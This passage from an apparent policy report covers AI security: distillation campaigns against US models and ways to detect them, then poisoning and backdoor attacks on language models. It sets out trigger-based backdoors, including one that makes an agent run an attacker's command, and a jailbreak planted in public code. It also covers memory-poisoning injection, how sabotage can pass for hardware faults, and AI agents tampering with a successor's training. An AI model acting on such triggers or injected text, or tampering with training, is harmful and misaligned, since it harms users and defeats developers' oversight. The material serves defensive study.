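### How distillation works

The engineers begin by choosing tasks that the teacher does well and the student does badly. Maths problems and programming exercises are popular because a computer can check the answers. The engineers send the tasks to the teacher and save its responses. A worked solution is usually more useful than a bare answer, so they especially want the teacher's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Many developers hide this reasoning or show only a summary. The engineers may also ask the teacher to grade other models'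 answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a model's explanations of its grades also reveal its criteria for good work and how it detects errors.

Next they filter the answers, removing programs that don't run, solutions that reach the wrong result, and near-duplicates. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

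The training itself works as it does for any language model, except that the student now has to predict the teacher's text. The error for each fragment is:

error = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's fragment)

If the student gave the teacher's chosen fragment a 20 per cent chance, the error is 1.61. The error falls to 0.51 once training raises that chance to 60 per cent. After enough examples, the student tends to answer as the teacher would, even on new questions of a similar kind. A developer distilling its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to all the fragments it didn't choose, but an outsider usually sees only the text.

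Distillation saves time because the student model doesn't have to find good solutions by itself. If the student solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 1,000 attempts to produce one good example to learn from, while a teacher that succeeds half the time needs about two. The rival doesn't have to break into anything. But unlike a thief who has the weights, it needs a decent model to start from, and it gets only the abilities it thought to ask about.

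### Lawful and disputed distillation

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and some models' licences let anyone distil them. The Straits Times notes that distillation isn't illegal and is common around the world. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. A researcher who ignores that rule but uses an account in their own name may have done nothing worse than break a contract.

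The American companies' main complaint is large-scale deception. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes resellers that get around this by opening thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. Some also use access keys stolen from real customers, or save their own customers' conversations without permission and sell them as training data.

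How a campaign obtains a model's answers affects whether it meets the compromise test. On the usual reading, questioning the model through a purchased account does not compromise the seller's system. But using a stolen key gives access that neither the company nor the key's owner authorised, and secretly saving a customer's conversation breaches that customer's confidentiality. A campaign that relies on either method meets the compromise test, and it meets both tests if it also saves the rival time.

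### The allegations

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February. It accuses three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
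| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched details of the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It says MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic detected it, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check the underlying records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter. It also has a political one, since it argues on the same page that distillation strengthens the case for export controls. However, OpenAI has made similar accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had developed ways round its access restrictions.

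The alleged scale has since grown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* reports on a letter to two senators that accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026.

On 8 September 2026 the American government made the same accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of fragments of text, in millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They judge that the Chinese government was likely aware of this, which is a weaker claim than that it ordered or paid for it. They also call distillation the core of the companies' development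 strategy and say it has brought "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower costs.

China rejected the American complaints. Its embassy in Washington called them a deliberate attack on the progress of Chinese AI, CNN reported, and a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, spoke of "unfounded accusations". Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, according to The Straits Times, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no concrete commitments.

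### Problems with the advisory's evidence

The advisory gives no figure for the time saved. Its claim that distillation is the core of the companies' work is based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is a poor guide to how much a company relies on distillation. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model describes one round of training on about 800,000 examples, over five times the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to the company. The true number of exchanges may be much higher, since Anthropic could count only the traffic to Claude that it managed to trace, but the traced exchanges alone don't show that DeepSeek depended on Claude.

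The agencies' account also conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out after that, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek released V3.1 two weeks after GPT-5, and V3.2 in December 2025, so "V3" could stand for the whole family. That explanation doesn't work for R1, whose last public update came out in May 2025. It also doesn't fit the period the agencies give, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models on the list, didn't exist until the end of September. The list was probably drafted carelessly, with several campaigns and several DeepSeek models merged into one. That wouldn't make the accusation false,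 but the list isn't a reliable guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and use under a permissive licence, so training on that model's answers isn't obviously improper.

The agencies have better support for their warning that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But DeepSeek's report said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though it accepted that its web data might contain some AI-written text. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay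 Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot has similarly denied that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model, and instead credits changes to the model's design.

### How much distillation helps, and where it stops

Published experiments leave little doubt that distillation can transfer narrow skills cheaply. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained one copy of an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights by trial and error, and another on answers from DeepSeek's R1 model. On a hard American school mathematics competition, the first copy scored 47 per cent and the second 72.6 per cent, not far below R1's 79.8.

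Distillation can work with relatively few examples. In 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, a mostly American university group, trained a model of the same size on only 1,000 questions paired with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on the same competition rose from 8 problems out of 30 to 15. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected instead gave a score of 16. If that pattern holds more widely, a company that blocks 90 per cent of a distiller's traffic may prevent much less than 90 per cent of the benefit.

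The student probably had most of the necessary knowledge already, and the examples taught it to work through problems at length. That would explain why distillation works less well on weak students. Li, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models with up to 3 billion weights didn't consistently gain from long chains of reasoning and often learned more from shorter ones. Busbridge and colleagues at Apple studied distillation as a way of giving a model its basic abilities, and found that ordinary training works just as well once the student has enough data and computing power. A student can also learn less from a very strong teacher than from a weaker one.

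Distilled answers also make up a tiny share of what a large model learns from. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 fragments each, they would come to:

16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion fragments

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many. A rival still has to pay for that stage of training, called pretraining, and find the chips for it. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Lin that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the later refinement of a model, and so the smaller releases between flagship models. Restrictions on computing power do more to delay the flagships.

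American officials describe the benefit of distillation differently. A White House memorandum in April said that the copies don't reproduce the originals' full abilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). An unnamed official told Reuters that Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers replied that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The experiments fit their view better, at least for a whole model, but distillation could well be the largest factor for a single skill such as coding.

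The closest thing to a measurement of how much time distillation saves is a delay at Z.AI after American companies made distillation harder. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that the earlier access had been saving Z.AI perhaps a month or more. But it is one anonymous account of one model, and the same person expected new American limits on overseas computing to delay the launch further. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week.

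When it became harder to collect training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta, according to etnet's *智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型，因美設芯片限制及防蒸餾措施* (2026), a Hong Kong summary of the Reuters report. The quality of the next-best available teacher model therefore limits how much time a rival gains by distilling any one model.

### Signs of distillation

No single question gives a distiller away. A request to analyse some data is harmless, and becomes suspicious only when variations on it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of connected accounts. Defenders therefore look for patterns of use. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the main signals in the advisory, each of which also has innocent explanations:

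| Signal | Why it is suspicious | Who else might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Use around the clock with no idle periods | People sleep, and scripts don't | A company whose coding agents work overnight |
| A new account that reaches its limit at once | Most new customers try a service out first | A business moving over from a competitor |
| Many accounts acting in step | One organisation may be directing them | A university class doing the same exercise |
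| A personal subscription with the traffic of a large company | Someone may be sharing or reselling it | An enthusiast running several projects |

Anthropic's figures show why coordination is probably the most useful of these. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts comes to fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Shared payment methods, matching timing and similar prompts can connect accounts that look ordinary individually. The agencies also want developers and cloud companies to compare records, because a campaign spread over several services may look small to each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing such information by April, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

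Even a good detector will accuse many innocent people if distillers are rare. Imagine a service with 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, would give these results:

distillers flagged: 0.90 × 24,000 = 21,600

others flagged: 0.01 × 9,976,000 ≈ 99,800

More than four out of five flagged accounts would belong to innocent customers. If the company also required evidence that accounts were working together, and this cut false alarms to one in 10,000, it would flag only about 1,000 innocent customers. They would tend to be heavy users, who often pay the most and depend on the service for their work. Safety researchers are especially likely to be flagged, because they test models by asking thousands of slightly different versions of the same question.

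### The cost of altering answers

The company could ask those customers for proof of identity, slow their accounts down or close them. A wrongly accused customer would at least know about it and could complain. But the agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they merely suspect distillation, so that the answers are less useful for training. Help Net Security describes methods that include varying the style, reaching a correct answer by a different route, reasoning less deeply, and sending the user to a weaker model without saying so.

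Varying the style would hardly bother most people. Shallower reasoning and a weaker model are more serious, because the customer gets worse answers and has no reason to distrust them. An engineer might accept a faulty calculation from a model she had tested carefully a week earlier. The change defeats the purpose of protecting integrity, which is to let her rely on getting the model's normal output, though it isn't strictly a breach of integrity because the company authorised the change to its own service.

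The advisory recognises part of this problem and says that companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour. Otherwise an evaluator might certify a model based on answers that ordinary customers don't get. An ordinary business wouldn't be warned. It would be fairer if companies made hidden changes only in confirmed cases and used visible measures, such as identity checks, in suspected ones. But a distiller would then learn sooner that the company had noticed, which is presumably why the agencies prefer secrecy.

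It is also hard to make an answer useless to a student model but still useful to a customer, because both benefit when it is correct and well explained. The advisory suggests differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's output. Researchers developed it to hide whether a particular person's record was in a dataset, and enough noise to conceal a model's skills would probably spoil its answers too. In 2025, Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed a more targeted method, which steers the teacher's reasoning towards wording that is bad for a student to learn from. In their tests, it harmed students much more than teachers, but the reasoning became less natural to read and the teacher lost some accuracy as the protection grew stronger. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that won't degrade the service for legitimate customers, but it hasn't published evidence that they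 achieve this.

### Sanctions and legislation

American officials have threatened penalties more often than they have imposed them. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. He said the same of the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts exports to the organisations on it. When Reuters asked about the subject on 17 November, the Commerce Department pointed to earlier statements such as Bessent's. The State Department sanctioned Linwei Ding's company and four others in October, but for files taken from Google, not for distillation.

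Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would have officials identify organisations in China and Russia that improperly copy American models through queries, and consider whether to put them on the Entity List or use the president's emergency economic powers against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without objection, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

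Critics of the bill object that it relies too heavily on companies' terms of service, as 何 explains. These private contracts differ between companies and can change at any time, so a developer could in effect rewrite the grounds for federal sanctions by editing its website. The critics would limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation, so that it doesn't simply repeat what AI companies have told it. That seems reasonable, given the muddled dates in the September advisory.

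A Republican and a Democrat introduced a second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, in the House in October. It would give NIST 180 days to begin working with companies on a definition of a distillation attack and on voluntary standards for detecting and preventing one, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). The article mentions no penalties in the bill, but an agreed definition would make it easier to write some.

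The Entity List may do little against distillation. It can make American chips harder for a company to buy, but it doesn't stop anyone from questioning a chatbot under a false name. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, under the name Zhipu, and the agencies say that by mid-2026 it had distilled billions of fragments from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

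## Corrupting AI systems

An integrity attack changes an AI system, or something it depends on, without the owner's authorisation, so that the system behaves differently. Distillation, by contrast, does not change the model being queried. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that integrity attacks get too little attention. RAND has defined security levels for keeping model weights secret, and companies protect availability because outages cost them revenue, but nobody has drawn up similar levels for integrity.

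### What the attacker wants

An attacker may simply want to degrade a model, for example by making it less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and place it at the easier end of their scale of attacks. It is also fairly easy to notice, because developers regularly measure what their models can do.

A backdoor makes an AI model fail only under conditions the attacker chooses. One example is an autonomous drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker on the battlefield, then malfunctions or doesn't engage the target. An enemy could paint the marker on its own vehicles. The army that bought the drone might test it on thousands of vehicles and find nothing wrong because none carried the marker.

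An attacker may also want the model to always favour the attacker's interests. The simple version is a political bias, such as an assistant that consistently sides with the Chinese Communist Party. Evaluators can find this by asking many questions on sensitive subjects, although they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Removing the bias without making the model worse is harder than finding it. The extreme version is a "secret loyalty", where the model works out for itself how to advance the attacker's goals and doesn't need a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne put this at the hardest end of their scale. They think current models aren't capable enough for it, but that models may be soon.

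### Where an alteration can enter

Anyone can publish text on the web and hope that a developer collects it, but an outsider can't control whether the text survives the developer's filters, ends up in a training run, or has the intended effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can plant text in the public discussion areas of ordinary web pages, so they needn't rely on well-known sources such as Wikipedia. The paper also presents a method for estimating how much planted text would remain after a developer had collected and cleaned its data, a question earlier studies had largely ignored.

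Banerjee and Aarne cite one case of this working on a leading model. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator reported that DeepSeek's R1 had learned to drop its safeguards from text the researcher had placed in public code repositories. The evidence is the attacker's own account, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a model learned such text in training or found it in a web search while answering.

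The later stages of training use smaller and mostly private datasets, so an attacker usually needs someone inside the developer or one of its suppliers. That person could also read the filtering rules and write examples that pass them. A small number of poisoned examples can be enough at this stage. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned 90 of the 4,500 examples (2 per cent) that taught a model to refuse harmful requests, and the trigger then worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Outsiders can sometimes influence this stage too, because some developers train on users' ratings and an organised group could repeatedly rate bad answers highly.

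Attackers can compromise an AI system by altering its code, without teaching the model anything. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a malicious program hidden in a model's files can run as soon as an engineer loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against this. Attackers can also tamper with free software that developers use, as they did with LiteLLM before the breach at Mercor. They could plant faults in training software to make a model worse or waste computing power. Banerjee and Aarne leave such attacks out of their study but consider them quite plausible, especially in an AI arms race between the United States and China.

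Once a developer has saved a model's weights, an intruder can change them directly. Random changes tend to cause a sudden rise in the model's errors. A more worrying attack is to train a corrupted version elsewhere and replace the real one with it.

A deployed model can misbehave without any change to its weights because it acts on the text it reads, as with the hidden email instructions in the Copilot case. Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next, and *Hidden in Memory* (2026) examines attacks that plant false entries in those notes, which the agent later acts on. The paper reports that a model's internal activity differs when it reads such material, especially in its middle and later layers. An operator could use that difference to detect the attack as it happens.

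### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne rank the possible attackers, mostly by motive, skill and access:

| Attacker | How likely to try | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Most likely | Strong motives, large budgets and a record of attacking nuclear and industrial systems, though exposure would have diplomatic costs |
| Insiders | Moderately likely | They already have access and know where monitoring is weak, but risk prosecution |
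| Terrorist groups | Moderately likely, with less chance of success | They might want to spread propaganda or damage weapons, but have little money or skill and would mostly have to poison public data |
| AI agents with goals of their own | Probably not yet able to | A capable one might tamper with the training of its successor |
| Criminals | Unlikely | Theft and ransom pay better for less effort |

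The ranking is a judgement, because too few cases are known to base it on counts. The first two groups overlap, because a state can recruit an employee. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. They think states are unlikely to sabotage AI models at present, because AI isn't yet essential to developing weapons, but they expect that to change. The best-known public cases involve an intern, a lone researcher and a propaganda network.

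### The ByteDance intern

In late 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sued a former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), accusing him of deliberately attacking the systems it used to train language models, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). The company said he had tampered with the code of an internal project in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. It dismissed him in August.

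Accounts of the damage differ widely. Marketing-Interactive reported that ByteDance denied online rumours that the incident involved more than 8,000 chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars. The company said that the tampering had disrupted one research project but no official projects or other business, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). ByteDance's claims are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and the company had reasons both to play down the damage in public and to put a high figure on it in court.

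Tian was a capable researcher. Yicai's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins global AI paper award* reported that a paper on image generation he had written with colleagues at ByteDance and Peking University won an award that December at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. If ByteDance's account is right, he became a saboteur because of a grievance, without being recruited by a foreign state.

### Seeding the web with propaganda

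In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported on a pro-Russian network of about 150 websites called Pravda. The sites mostly copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that they published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, and The Decoder found that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which suggests that the articles may be meant for machines.

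NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33 per cent of their answers. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researchers who first called the network's activity "LLM grooming" wrote only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

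A later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. Its tests, run from Manchester and Bern, put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots. According to a summary by UTS (2025), 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute these answers mainly to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a chatbot finds mostly propaganda.

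Both tests were small. NewsGuard used only stories that the network had spread, so its 33 per cent figure doesn't measure the rate for ordinary questions about Russia. The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist could fill a data void on purpose. Lawfare describes how false stories can reach chatbots through deliberate seeding and through repetition on fringe sites.

Neither result shows that the network corrupted a model's training. Many chatbots search the web before answering, so they may have found the stories there. In that case the operator can block the sites, but a model that learned the stories in training might need more training to correct it.

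Seeding is a borderline case under the compromise test because the network publishes on its own sites and the developer chooses to collect the text. It seems reasonable to count text written to plant a hidden behaviour as compromise, since no developer would knowingly authorise that. Ordinary propaganda that a model happens to repeat is closer to a data-quality problem.

### The 250-document experiment

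A network that can publish millions of articles may have far more capacity than it needs to plant a simple backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) reports an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase, and behave normally otherwise.

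They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is calculated from the same error that a model minimises in training:

perplexity = e^(average error per fragment)

A perplexity of 200 means the text is about as hard to predict as a series of random picks from 200 equally likely fragments. A rise of 50 already made the text noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack didn't succeed with 100.

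The largest models learned from 260 billion fragments of text, and the 250 documents contained about 420,000:

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016 per cent

Earlier researchers assumed an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the largest models, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of this length. The new result suggests that adding clean data doesn't weaken the attack much, so a bigger training set may be no safer.

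However, producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to teach a model, and anyone who set off the trigger would notice it. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code. The experiment also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages of training. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour.

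They also tested a more harmful backdoor, added during fine-tuning, whose trigger made a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But an attacker would normally need inside help to reach fine-tuning data.

Anthropic also points out that the hard part for an attacker was never writing enough documents, but getting them into the training data. Filters make this harder. If a filter removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, the attacker has to get this many past collection to leave 250 in place:

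250 ÷ 0.001 = 250,000

Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation to show how accurate filters need to be, since even 250,000 documents would be a tiny share of a very large dataset. The calculation is also somewhat reassuring, because 250,000 documents with the same odd trigger would be much easier to notice than 250. But filters also discard good text. A filter that wrongly removed 1 per cent of a 100-trillion-fragment dataset would lose a trillion fragments, almost four times what the largest models in the experiment learned from.

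Some poisoned data may also be very hard to filter out. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fine-tuning attack in which an AI judge failed to pick out the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent run a command chosen by the attacker, through the whole training process. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion fragments of text, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer.

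The backdoor survived. In the largest model, one kind of trigger still worked on 92.7 per cent of test tasks and another on 10.5 per cent, counting a task if any of 32 attempts succeeded. Without the trigger, the agents gave the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts. The poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general tests of ability and the clean model 58.3 per cent, so ordinary testing did not reveal the problem.

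But by the researchers' figures, this attack took about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1 per cent of the data, which is 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. With only 2,500 documents and the less effective trigger, the backdoor worked on 1.4 per cent of tasks, though this result comes from a single training run. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents on the web can take over an agent.

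The evidence on whether clean training removes a backdoor is mixed. The later training in this experiment left the backdoor mostly intact, and Microsoft notes an earlier Anthropic finding that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, by contrast, a round of clean training switched off a backdoor planted in the previous stage. Neither developers nor attackers can therefore be sure whether a backdoor will survive later training.

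### Scanning a model for backdoors

A buyer who downloads a finished model may know nothing about its training. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for this situation, based on three signs it had noticed in backdoored models. First, the models tend to reveal parts of the data used to poison them. Second, when the trigger appears in a prompt, they focus on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and their answers become much less varied. Third, an incomplete version of the trigger often works, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording. The scanner gets the model to repeat memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs.

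In their own paper on the scanner, Microsoft's researchers reported that it found 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. That is a hit rate of 88 per cent, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass 13 in a row about 5 per cent of the time:

0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055

The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft says the scanner has more difficulty with triggers that lead to varied output, such as insecure code. It may miss some other kinds of backdoor. A phrase that resembles the trigger doesn't always activate the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a different method on a backdoored model. The method ranked phrases similar to the trigger first, but none of them produced the hidden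 behaviour. They could still show an investigator where to look.

Someone who has a clean original model can check a fine-tuned version for backdoors by comparing the two models' weights. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) caught every backdoored model in its tests this way. It also flagged two of six clean models when the researchers changed the training settings, which matters because legitimate developers constantly change theirs. After the researchers corrected for the size of the weight changes, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. The models were small, and the threshold for one model family was based on a single clean model.

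Other methods check a model's answers while it runs. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5 per cent accuracy with no false alarms. If half of the answers tested came from triggered prompts, the detector missed 15 per cent of the triggered answers. The test covered only one backdoored model, whose triggered answers were unusually blatant.

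Detection is much easier for someone who already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used patterns of activity inside a model to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. This could help an investigator confirm a suspicion, but a defender usually starts without knowing the trigger.

### Faults that look like sabotage

When a training run goes wrong, sabotage is rarely the most likely cause. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. It attributed about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty chips caused 148 and software bugs caused 54. Six came from silent data corruption, in which a chip miscalculates without reporting an error.

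A saboteur who crashed such a run once a week would have added about eight interruptions. If faults happen independently, their number over such a period would typically vary by about:

√419 ≈ 20

The extra eight would therefore not stand out. One deliberate crash a day would add 54, which probably would.

Alterations that don't stop the run are harder to count. Meta found six cases of silent corruption, or one every nine days, but may have missed others. If an intruder corrupted a calculation every few weeks, engineers might blame a failing chip.

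Sudden rises in the error, which Banerjee and Aarne think would reveal tampering with weights, also happen in honest training runs. Google saw about 20 while training its PaLM model in 2022. The engineers dealt with each one by going back to an earlier checkpoint and skipping some of the data. When they later trained on the same data from a different checkpoint, the error didn't jump, so the data alone hadn't caused the rises. A team looking for poisoning could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the data was poisoned.

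Sabotage is even easier to hide when it looks like a failed experiment. If a new training method makes a model worse, engineers will usually suspect the method, and they will usually be right. A saboteur who quietly breaks the code for a good method might persuade the developer to abandon it. Hardware faults tend to recur on the same machine, so engineers can move the job to another machine and see whether the problem persists. If problems recur with one team's jobs or one person's logins, someone should check who changed the code.

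### Four integrity checks and what they miss

A developer can sign its data and weights. It calculates a hash, a short number that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one bit of the file. An authorised person then signs the hash, and anyone who uses the file can check that it still matches the signed hash. This is a good defence against a swapped model, and an operator can repeat the check while the model is in service. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend recording where each piece of data came from and requiring several people to approve changes.

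A signature shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone approved it. If a poisoned web page was already in the training data, the developer will sign it along with everything else. Signatures also don't help much during training, because the weights are supposed to change at every step.

Reproducible runs fill part of that gap. If the developer records the data order, settings and random seeds, and makes the chips calculate in a repeatable way, another team can rerun part of the training from a checkpoint and should get the same weights. Recording every step would be impractical. Training on 15 trillion fragments, at 15 million a step, takes a million steps, and saving a two-terabyte model after each would require two million terabytes. The team would therefore check a sample. If an intruder had interfered with 20 separate stretches of the run and the team reran a random 5 per cent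 of all stretches, its chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

If the intruder had interfered with only one stretch, the chance would be 5 per cent. A mismatch could also come from a faulty chip. If the data was poisoned, a perfect rerun would reproduce the backdoor.

Comparing successive checkpoints can show when a model changed. Investigators can start with a sudden drop in ability, or a change in the weights larger than the training settings would explain. But a backdoor may cause neither. In the 250-document experiment, the models learned to respond to the trigger partway through training while their ordinary writing stayed normal, so tests without the trigger would have missed the backdoor.

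The most expensive check is independent retraining, in which a separate team trains a second model and compares its behaviour with the first. This can expose tampering with the original team's code or machines, but if both teams use the same poisoned data, both models may learn the backdoor. If they use different data, the models will answer many questions differently for reasons unrelated to tampering, and the comparison may never include the backdoor's trigger.

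Training a smaller copy would be cheaper but could make poisoned data look safe. A random twentieth of the data would contain only about 12 of 250 poisoned documents, and even 100 were too few in the experiment. The agent backdoor also worked less often in small models. In the work by Hu and colleagues, the more effective trigger worked on 92.7 per cent of tasks in the largest model and 13.1 per cent in the smallest.

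A corrupted model could pass all of these checks, so Banerjee and Aarne, as well as Hu and colleagues, also recommend limiting the harm it can do in use. An operator can run an agent in an isolated environment, check its commands before they run, and require a person to approve the risky ones. These measures suit a coding assistant better than an autonomous drone, which may have to act when nobody is in contact with it.

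## Disabling or slowing AI systems

An availability attack stops an AI system from working or makes it too slow to be useful. The harm depends largely on whether the attack hits a service people are using or a cluster of chips training the next model.

Most chatbot users can wait out a three-hour outage, but an army that relies on a model to search drone footage may need it during those hours. A training cluster isn't serving users, so a three-hour stoppage there usually only delays the developer's model by about three hours. If the attacker also destroys the saved checkpoints, the developer may have to repeat weeks of training.

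### How AI data centres differ from supercomputers

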